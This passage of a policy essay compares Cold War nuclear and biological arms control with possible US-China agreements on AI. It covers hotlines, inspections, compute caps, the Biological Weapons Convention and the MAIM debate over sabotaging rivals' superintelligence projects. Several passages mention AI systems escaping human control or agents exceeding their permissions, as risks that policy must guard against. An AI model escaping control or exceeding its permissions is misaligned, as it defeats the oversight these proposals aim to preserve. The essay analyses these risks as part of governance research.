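The day after the navies signed their agreement, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two more in Moscow. Both agreements came from two and a half years of negotiation known as the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers.

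The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences because each side feared what the other might do if it were well defended. A country that expected to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might risk striking first. Its rival, knowing this, might strike even earlier, or build enough extra missiles to overwhelm the defences. Both governments therefore agreed to leave most of their own people exposed. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and the two governments cut this to one site each in 1974.

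The interim agreement left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. Nixon could accept this because the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not limit, and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

Each side checked the other with its own satellites and listening posts, known in the treaties as "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with these or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. This monitoring exposed at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials claimed it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 they admitted the violation, and they later dismantled the radar.

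Satellite images showed missile silos but not the number of warheads inside each missile, so the negotiators limited launchers. Both governments largely kept the agreement, but they then put more warheads on each missile. Their stocks of long-range warheads grew by thousands during the 1970s, which increased their power to destroy each other.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which a treaty with Moscow could not restrain. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, and Russia abandoned another arms treaty the day after the withdrawal took effect. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as a response to American missile defences.

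### The INF Treaty

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit any city in western Europe. The United States responded in 1983 by deploying missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. Leaders on either side might have had to decide whether to retaliate before they knew if a warning was real.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow gave up more than twice as many, but in return Washington gave up the missiles that most threatened the Soviet Union.

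Satellites alone could not verify a ban on missiles that could be moved by truck and hidden in sheds. The two countries therefore exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and visited sites at short notice. For thirteen years each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a legal long-range missile whose first stage was similar to that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the gate to tell the two apart.

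These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. In 2014 Washington publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Moscow denied it and made accusations of its own, and there was no longer an inspection system that could settle the argument. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Trump had also complained that China, which never joined the treaty, was free to build the banned missiles.

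### The end of New START

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, set limits that satellites could help to check and provided for inspections on the ground. Each side could deploy no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits. He said he could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

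The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if Trump did the same, but Trump ignored the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020, and Beijing refuses to join. On the day the treaty expired, the American and Russian armed forces agreed to restore a high-level communication channel suspended in 2021.

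The Russian government said in September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (*Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). The three leaders met in Shenzhen the following month, where they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). Their reaffirmation repeats an old principle and does not limit any weapons.

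*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), attributes the recent collapses of nuclear agreements to a wider geopolitical breakdown. This explains Russia's suspension of New START well, but third countries also mattered. Bush left the ABM Treaty because of North Korea and Iran, and Trump's objections to the INF Treaty and to a simple extension of New START concerned China. Limits on weapons are hard to maintain when only two countries accept them and others are catching up. The hotline and the rules at sea avoided this problem because neither country gave up weapons under them.

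### The case for learning from nuclear history

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) argued that this history should guide policy on AI. Henry Kissinger helped negotiate the 1972 agreements as Nixon's national security adviser, and Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. Their argument was that Washington and Moscow discovered "islands of shared interests" while each was still trying to gain superiority, not that AI resembles a bomb.

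Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, because a new nuclear state, or terrorists who stole a warhead from either country, could threaten them both. They supported the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and told each other how they guarded their arsenals. In 2023, Kissinger and Allison saw the United States and China in a similar position, as the only countries able to train the most advanced AI. They wanted the two presidents to discuss privately which uses of AI could be catastrophic and how each government was preventing them. Scientists from both countries would advise the leaders, and an international agency might follow.

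Kissinger and Allison had little hope for a worldwide pause or a global authority over AI. They compared such ideas to the Baruch plan and argued that no great power has ever given up a technology it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Their advice therefore supports limited cooperation more than a mutual limit on AI development. Kissinger had been gloomier in 2019, when he said that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). If he is right, governments have a reason to keep their most useful military systems secret, including from treaty inspectors.

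### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments owned the missiles that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit, whereas private companies develop most frontier AI. An American president would need legislation, or the companies' consent, to carry out many promises about their models. Private companies can still be inspected, as Hercules was when Soviet inspectors were stationed at its factory in Magna, Utah, under the INF Treaty. Inspecting AI companies would be harder, because Hercules made rocket motors for the government, while AI companies sell the same models to millions of customers and have commercial secrets to protect.

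AI's many uses are a bigger obstacle to arms control than its ownership. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Warships look different from merchant ships, so inspectors can count them without learning much else. Nuclear technology's military and civilian uses are harder to tell apart, but only a small industry uses it, and inspectors can watch its few large sites. AI's uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control. To confirm that a data centre was not doing forbidden military work, inspectors might have to see so much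 that they learned industrial secrets or found weaknesses in weapons.

They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance by requiring armed forces to use special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from important markets. This could make some weapons easier to monitor, but a government planning to cheat would leave off the marks. The scheme also does little about general-purpose models, which could escape human control or help someone make a pathogen even if no army used them.

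AI models also differ from missiles because they can be easily copied. When Soviet soldiers blew up an SS-20, American inspectors knew that the missile was gone and could watch the factory for a replacement. A trained AI model is a set of files, so a company could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Once a developer has released a model with open weights, it can't recall it. This weakens Kissinger and Allison's comparison with nuclear proliferation, since two leading countries can't jointly control a technology if companies in either one publish it. The United States and China could still try to control the most capable models before release.

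AI also "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as Rendall and colleagues put it. But chips are physical objects that governments can count, at least in principle, so a compute cap would resemble the limits on launchers in SALT I. The main weakness of those limits was that both countries could put more warheads on each missile, and between 1972 and 1979 they did so while keeping roughly the same number of missiles. AI developers can likewise train better models on the same number of chips by improving their methods, so a cap that stayed the same for five years would allow much more powerful AI at the end than at the beginning.

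The speed of AI development leaves less time to negotiate such terms. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and the INF Treaty came six years after negotiations on those missiles began. If the American lead over China is six to nine months, developers on both sides might release several generations of models before diplomats finished a comparable treaty. A hotline is much quicker to arrange. Washington and Moscow agreed on one within eight months of the Cuban missile crisis.

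The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* cites export controls as an objection to Kissinger and Allison's plan. The Cold War gives some reason for optimism, because the two superpowers reached all five agreements while the United States and its allies were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. But Washington never asked Moscow to help enforce that embargo. Beijing would more readily accept a joint effort to keep advanced AI from terrorists if the effort did not depend on the chip rules aimed at Chinese companies.

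### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people want to copy the fear that made Washington and Moscow cautious, rather than the agreements they signed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls its version of this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

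They reason that when a country is close to building superintelligence before anyone else, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project. The rivals may die along with everyone else if the country loses control of the system, and it may dominate them if it keeps control. They also have the means to sabotage it, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, AI companies guard their systems poorly, and advanced chips come from a fragile supply chain. A government that understands this should expect an attack before it finishes building superintelligence, so it has less reason to try.

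Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a ladder of increasingly severe responses. It starts with espionage and covert interference in training, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and the last steps could include attacks unrelated to AI. A government that sees the early steps has a chance to back down. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that a country's rivals should respond with sabotage if it lets a large fleet of AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They also favour inspections and talks to clarify what each side would tolerate.

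Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* divides the idea into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that great powers will threaten one another's superintelligence projects whether or not anyone approves. The recommendation is that they make this threat stable and use it to slow development. Someone can accept the prediction and still prefer to make sabotage less likely.

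In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND objected to the recommendation. They argued that without using nuclear weapons, neither country can hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry. Spies are unlikely to know a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, and AI research has no obvious moment to attack. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a mistake could start a conflict, which the three called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr later restated their main arguments in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

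They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A country that gives up its project under threat loses roughly what it would lose if its rival attacked. Suppose that winning is worth *V* to a country, that sabotage would stop its project with probability *s*, and that an attack would do it harm *L* beyond the loss of the project. Leaving aside the money it spends, the country gains by racing whenever (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *s* × *L*. If *V* is 100 and sabotage works nine times in ten, *L* has to be more than about 11 to deter it. Attacks that only damage the project may not do that much further harm. The rival would then have to threaten the country's power grid or armed forces, which would raise the risk of war.

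David Abecassis came to a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM* (2025), a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He listed seven conditions for successful deterrence. The forbidden act must require crossing a red line that the other side can monitor and both sides can understand. The country making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The expected punishment must outweigh the gains, and the threatened country must respond to costs and benefits.

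Abecassis thought the red line was the weakest part. AI systems take over research gradually, so no single step would clearly justify an attack, and by the time they could do research without people, there might be little time left to respond. A rival could demand inspections to detect when the line was crossed, but it would need a credible threat to get them, and its threat would not be credible without them. He also doubted that sabotage could do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed both countries' AI programmes but did not stop them.

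Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most forecasts give autonomous AI research months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They argued that deterrence can work without exact red lines, since American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would provoke nuclear retaliation. They also valued delay, because they aimed to hold off a dangerous race for some years until governments could build a system they could verify. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect such deterrence to slow AI rather than stop it for good.

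These replies show that sabotage could be useful without being perfect, but false alarms would still be dangerous. Under the ABM Treaty, both countries left themselves vulnerable so that neither would expect to benefit from attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja also want countries to avoid heavily protecting their AI projects, but in order to make a first attack possible. Mazarr therefore argues that the plan reverses the logic of MAD. The false belief in a missile gap mostly wasted money, but a similar error under MAIM could lead one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres.

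Mazarr would prefer that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, protect their data centres and prepare their societies for accidents and misuse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient. These proposals would reduce the temptation to attack but also make it harder to stop a project that was about to escape human control. Mazarr can accept that because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Someone who expects it to arrive suddenly has more reason to keep sabotage available as a last resort.

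### Which agreements transfer best

The five Cold War agreements differed greatly in how much each side had to know about the other, and this largely determines how useful each agreement is as a model for AI.

| Cold War agreement | Nearest equivalent for AI | What each side has to observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | A line for serious AI incidents | Whether the other side answers | A government may stay silent to show displeasure |
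| Openness about warhead locks | Sharing ways to prevent theft and unauthorised use | Nothing | Some methods also make AI more useful to an army |
| Incidents at Sea | Rules for armed drones and uncrewed ships | Behaviour in the open | Cyberattacks are harder to see and to attribute |
| SALT I and ABM | A cap on chips or data centres | How many chips exist and where they are | Better methods get more from the same chips |
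| INF | Inspectors in data centres | What the chips are computing | Inspectors may learn valuable secrets |

The hotline and the openness about locks apply best to AI. Neither depended on trust or on counting anything, and each side could benefit without giving up weapons. Even an American official who wants to win the race above all else benefits if Beijing can quickly explain that a runaway AI system, not the Chinese army, is attacking an American network.

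A line to Beijing may be less reliable than the one to Moscow, where hourly tests at least ensured that someone was always there. China suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The following February, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 would need staff on both sides with orders to answer even during a quarrel.

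Rules like those in the Incidents at Sea Agreement would suit AI systems that armed forces use in the open. A naval officer can see whether a Chinese drone has come too close without knowing what software controls it. Such observation could not verify the pledge Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014, but dangerous encounters have continued, partly because Beijing objects to any American patrols near its coast. As in the Black Sea in 1988, rules for safe conduct don't settle who has the right to be there. Rules for drones could still prevent accidents that neither government wants.

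Treaties like SALT I and the INF Treaty are what people usually mean by arms control, but they are the weakest models for the near future. They worked because the weapons they limited were hard to copy and had few civilian uses, and the INF Treaty also required inspectors to live beside a rival's factory for years. They remain relevant to anyone who wants to limit AI development itself, because the simpler agreements never placed comparable limits on nuclear weapons. Both arsenals kept growing after the hotline opened, and a hotline for AI incidents would not slow AI development either.

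The warhead locks are a good model for sharing AI safety methods that, like the locks, make a system safer without making it more powerful. These include ways to protect a model's parameters from theft and to cut off an AI agent that exceeds its permissions. American officials could explain how such methods work but withhold details that would help someone defeat them, as their predecessors did with the locks.

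## The Biological Weapons Convention and the eradication of smallpox

In April 1972, six weeks before their first agreements on missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which went much further by banning a whole class of weapon. But it provides for no inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale. During the same years, Soviet and American doctors worked together to wipe out smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. People who want Washington to work with Beijing on shared dangers often cite smallpox, while those who distrust Beijing cite the Convention.

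### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had developed biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that it would destroy them and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. He did not ask any other country to do the same first. A case study summarised in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) traces the decision to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

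Biological weapons had little military value for the United States. They acted slowly, and commanders could not be sure whom they would harm. Nixon spoke of their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, so it gained little from a second kind of weapon of mass destruction. A poorer country might gain a great deal, and American laboratories that perfected such weapons would be showing it how to make them. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Henry Kissinger from the university, pressed this argument on the White House.

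Nixon also had political reasons. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which drew criticism abroad, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army site in Utah that tested nerve agents. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would have difficulty there until Washington settled its policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Yost hoped the United States would ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The US State Department's official history describes Nixon's announcement as partly a way to prepare the Senate for the ratification vote. The Senate did not approve the protocol until December 1974, mostly because of a dispute over tear gas and herbicides.

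Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his advisers thought the armed forces could do without, but he kept chemical weapons. An order he signed the same day retained them to deter other countries from using theirs, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *United States Policy on Chemical Warfare Program and Bacteriological/Biological Research Program*.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted that the treaty also ban chemical weapons, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Convention took effect in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". They must also destroy any they have or convert them to peaceful use.

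The ban depends on purpose because medical researchers need to handle the same microbes as weapon makers. Someone who finds a laboratory working on a dangerous disease therefore can't establish a violation without knowing what the work is for. This makes the ban harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can count.

A member that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation. Moscow would not have accepted inspections, and American officials did not insist on them because the United States had already given up its biological weapons and could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

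This arrangement could do little to deter cheating. Suppose a government expects to gain *g* by breaking the treaty, and that others would catch it with probability *p* and then impose a loss *L*. Leaving aside any scruples about breaking the law, it gains by cheating whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *L*. Because there were no inspectors and a great power could use its veto in the Security Council, both *p* and *L* were small. The Convention could therefore restrain a great power only if *g* was close to zero. Nixon's advisers believed this was true of the United States, but Soviet leaders thought they had a lot to gain.

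### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In about 1973, a year after signing the Convention, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products but secretly worked on biological weapons, as did the defence ministry's laboratories. Senior scientists had persuaded the leadership that advances in genetics would have military uses and that the country was falling behind. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

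Many people in the programme also assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. The lack of inspections had hidden Soviet cheating from the Americans and American compliance from the Soviets. As with the missile gap, a false belief about the rival helped justify a large military programme.

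In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet industrial city now called Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. After Western newspapers reported the outbreak, American intelligence analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention, and their already bad relations got worse.

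The clues were suggestive, but a government could still deny them. Meselson thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible, and in 1988 he helped Soviet doctors present it in the United States. He could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept notes and samples from the autopsies. Meselson's team also interviewed the victims' relatives and worked out where each victim had been during the day.

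Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) mapped these places in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* and showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat would not have sickened people in a straight line downwind. Obtaining this evidence took fifteen years and required the fall of the Soviet government. Meselson called the finding "definitive proof" in The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

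Even this proof did not show what the laboratory had been making. The general in charge of Russia's biological defences said the laboratory's work in 1979 had included an anthrax vaccine, which the Convention allows. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet programme mostly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992.

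### Yeltsin's admission and the visits that followed

Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the outbreak. As president of Russia, he acknowledged in April 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme, and ordered an end to it. In May he said the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. That September Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open laboratories to one another's experts.

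American and British teams visited several civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited Western ones, including drug company plants. The Russians demanded the same access they gave, which the companies disliked. The three governments meant to extend the visits to military laboratories, which raised the most important questions, but they never agreed on the terms, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s. Western officials have still not been inside Russia's main military biological sites.

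The U.S. State Department (2025) concludes that Russia is violating the Convention, and says that Russia never dismantled the Soviet programme but absorbed and developed it. The department cites expensive renovations at a military institute near Moscow where Soviet scientists once worked on viruses for use as weapons. Russia denies the charge. The construction is a reason for suspicion, but as with Compound 19, outsiders cannot see what the scientists inside are doing.

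Inspectors have uncovered one large secret biological weapons programme, in Iraq. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations gave its inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. Iraq denied for four years that it had made biological weapons, then admitted it in 1995 after the inspectors traced purchases it could not explain. Inspections can therefore expose a secret programme, at least in a defeated country that cannot refuse entry, but no great power has accepted similar inspections.

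### Why Washington rejected a protocol in 2001

In the 1990s members of the Convention tried to agree on a milder system. Their draft protocol would have required governments to declare their most relevant laboratories, receive short visits and accept investigations if others suspected a breach. The Bush administration rejected it in July 2001, after nearly seven years of talks. Responsible Statecraft, an American magazine that favours diplomacy, calls the protocol the last serious attempt to create a verification system.

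American negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch a country determined to cheat, and that visits would reveal secrets of American companies and of US defences against biological attack. Both could be true, because a visitor who sees part of a laboratory for a day may learn too little to prove a breach but enough to help a competitor.

Supporters replied that inspections can be useful without catching every cheat. A government running a programme the size of Biopreparat would have had to hide dozens of sites or explain to inspectors why the sites needed so many staff and so much secrecy. Each visit would have raised *p* a little. The American objection is much stronger for a laboratory with ten scientists.

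Within months, letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States. That October, the National Security Archive (2001) published its documents on Nixon's decision as background for a frightened public. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at the American army's biodefence laboratory had sent the letters, though a panel of experts found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove it. Treaty inspectors looking for state programmes would probably not stop an employee acting alone. Washington and Beijing both have reason to fear such a person, whatever they suspect about each other.

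### The Convention in 2026

The Convention had 189 members by the end of 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Since 1987, members have promised to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but only a little over 110 sent one in 2024, and nobody checks whether the declarations are complete.

In 2022 members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group, in which any country can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of August delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of a draft report. The rest included some long-standing disputes, such as whether members may refuse to export biological equipment to one another. Russia and Iran had raised the most objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally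 binding" in the passage on verification. The group's last session was due to open on 7 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

If countries agreed to the draft in December, it would create another group to work out ways of checking compliance, some of which might become binding later. Inspectors would still not visit any laboratory soon.

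In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised other members to use the political opening rather than study the details of the proposal, which were few. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes an event that American officials held in Geneva that December, where they suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations or spot worrying research. They barely connected it with verification and presented no working paper. Software could help analyse what members disclose, but it would have found nothing suspicious in the Soviet Union's declarations, because Soviet officials left out the incriminating information.

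### What Washington and Beijing accuse each other of

The U.S. State Department makes weaker accusations against China than against Russia. It believes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, so the programme would have continued for some years after China joined the Convention in 1984. It complains that China has never disclosed this programme, and it lacks the information to say whether China got rid of it. It also says that Chinese military medical institutions have researched toxins with possible military uses. The department says this research raises "concerns", whereas it finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the Convention.

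In 2005 American officials reported that China still had parts of an offensive biological weapons programme, in violation of the Convention, according to *China Biological Overview* by NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction. By 2010 they no longer made that claim, according to an NTI chronology (2021). The change may reflect better intelligence or more cautious drafting. The public can't tell which, because the evidence is secret.

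China denies the American accusations, which its defence ministry called unfounded and fabricated in 2023 (Zhang, 2023, *Chinese military opposes US' false accusations*). Chinese officials also make the same charge against the United States. In 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry complained about Fort Detrick, the American army's biological research centre, and about more than 200 laboratories that it said the United States had abroad. It added that the United States was the only country opposed to building a verification system.

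That last complaint has some force, because Washington did reject the protocol, and a government that refuses inspections is badly placed to demand proof of innocence from others. But China risks nothing by supporting inspections while it expects the Americans to block them. It has also passed up easier ways to calm suspicion, such as a frank declaration about the old programme, which would not require anyone's agreement. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Chinese officials had missed a video meeting about compliance, citing technical problems, after three years of meetings between the two sides.

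If China has no biological weapons, the treaty gives it no accepted way to prove that, and the United States can't prove that its own research is purely defensive either. Their mistrust now extends to harmless documents. In August 2026 the American delegation proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists that a Chinese university wrote with colleagues at Johns Hopkins University.

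### The campaign against smallpox

In June 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization (WHO) that the world eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union had only recently returned to the organisation after boycotting it for several years. In his speech, in Minneapolis, Zhdanov quoted a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had predicted that future nations would know the disease only from history.

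The Soviet government also had practical reasons to want smallpox eradicated. It had eliminated the disease at home in the 1930s, but travellers kept bringing it back from neighbouring countries, so Soviet doctors had to keep vaccinating everyone. The Soviet Union offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year for other countries. WHO's members adopted the goal of eradication in 1959 but gave it little money. The United States was then putting its effort into a campaign against malaria.

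American support grew in 1965, when President Johnson backed the smallpox campaign and agreed to pay for work in West and Central Africa. The following year WHO's members narrowly approved a proper budget, and Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, took charge in Geneva. He later recalled that the head of WHO expected the campaign to fail and wanted an American there to take the blame. Soviet officials kept supplying vaccine and sent specialists to work under Henderson, even though they had started the project and lost the leadership of it.

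The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine in all. The United States gave about 190 million, along with much of the money and many of the field staff. Laboratories in Canada and the Netherlands tested samples of the vaccine, so Henderson did not have to rely on any donor's claims about its quality. Teams increasingly searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it instead of trying to reach whole populations. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977.

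WHO then had to confirm that smallpox was gone. Teams searched each country for at least two years after its last known case and offered rewards for reports of new ones, and international commissions reviewed the results. China said it had eliminated smallpox in the early 1960s, when it was not taking part in WHO. In 1979 it let two foreign experts visit and gave them records to examine. A global commission certified the eradication of smallpox that December, and WHO's members declared the disease eradicated in May 1980.

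By then Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan, and the United States was organising a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Two months before the declaration, it had also publicly raised the issue of the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

### Why the campaign survived the Cold War

Both superpowers gained from the eradication of smallpox, and neither gained at the other's expense. In the late 1960s the United States was spending an estimated $150 million a year to keep out a disease it no longer had. The international campaign from 1967 to 1979 cost about $300 million in total. Once smallpox was gone, every country could stop vaccinating, and no government had reason to want the disease back in a rival's cities, because it could easily spread from there to its own.

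Governments could also see whether eradication was succeeding, because smallpox is hard to mistake for anything else. A country that hid an outbreak usually failed to contain it, so it harmed its own people first and could not keep the secret for long. Iran concealed cases in the early 1970s, and the infection spread through Iraq and Syria and reached Yugoslavia in 1972.

Neither side had to give up a weapon for the smallpox campaign. It required vaccine, money and doctors, none of which affected the military balance, and it did not restrict secret military work. Alibek wrote that the Soviet military kept smallpox as a weapon throughout these years, and that the programme grew after the disease had disappeared. The Soviet Union had promised not to have a biological weapons programme, but Zhdanov, who had started the eradication campaign, later chaired a scientific council that helped to direct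 one in secret, according to the memoirs of Igor Domaradskij, his deputy there.

The United States and Russia still hold the only known stocks of the smallpox virus, in Atlanta and Siberia. WHO's members have discussed destroying them since the 1980s but have repeatedly put it off because both governments want to keep their samples for research and as a precaution.

### What each case can support

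Advocates of cooperation conclude from the eradication of smallpox that the United States and China can handle a common danger even while they compete. The case supports that conclusion for work whose results both sides can see and which benefits each side regardless of what the other does in secret. It doesn't show that working together makes rivals trustworthy, since Soviet doctors and Soviet weapon makers served the same government. The cooperation was also slow, as the United States took seven years to give the campaign serious support and the whole effort took more than twenty.

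The Soviet breach of the Convention shows that a rival can learn very little from a signature when the signatory has much to gain by cheating and is unlikely to be caught. It also shows that such a deception can last a long time, since the Soviet Union kept it up for almost two decades, through an outbreak that killed dozens of people in a large city. Sceptics go further and conclude that a closed, authoritarian state will sign any treaty it can break undetected. One case can't establish that about China, which has different leaders and different reasons for acting, and the public evidence against China is thin.

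The Soviet violations do not by themselves show that the Convention was a mistake. CBW Events credits it with a major part in preventing biological weapons from becoming widespread. That is hard to test, because the weapons' drawbacks, which deterred Nixon, may have deterred other governments too. The treaty at least forced the Soviet Union to hide its work, and it gave Yeltsin a violation to admit. Critics can answer that it also gave Western governments a false sense of security.

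The United States lost little militarily by keeping a promise that the Soviet Union broke. It had decided to give up biological weapons before there was a treaty, and it would have had little use for them even if it had known about Biopreparat in 1973. An American official considering an agreement with China on AI could ask in advance whether the United States would regret having kept its side if Beijing cheated. It would not regret having stopped its own companies' models from helping terrorists, but it might well regret having kept to a joint cap on compute, so only the cap would need inspectors before anyone signed.

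## Keeping AI from helping to make biological weapons

The United States would give up little by stopping American models from helping terrorists make a biological weapon, but this might not achieve much, because the terrorists could use a Chinese model instead. Advocates of limited cooperation therefore cite this danger more often than any other.

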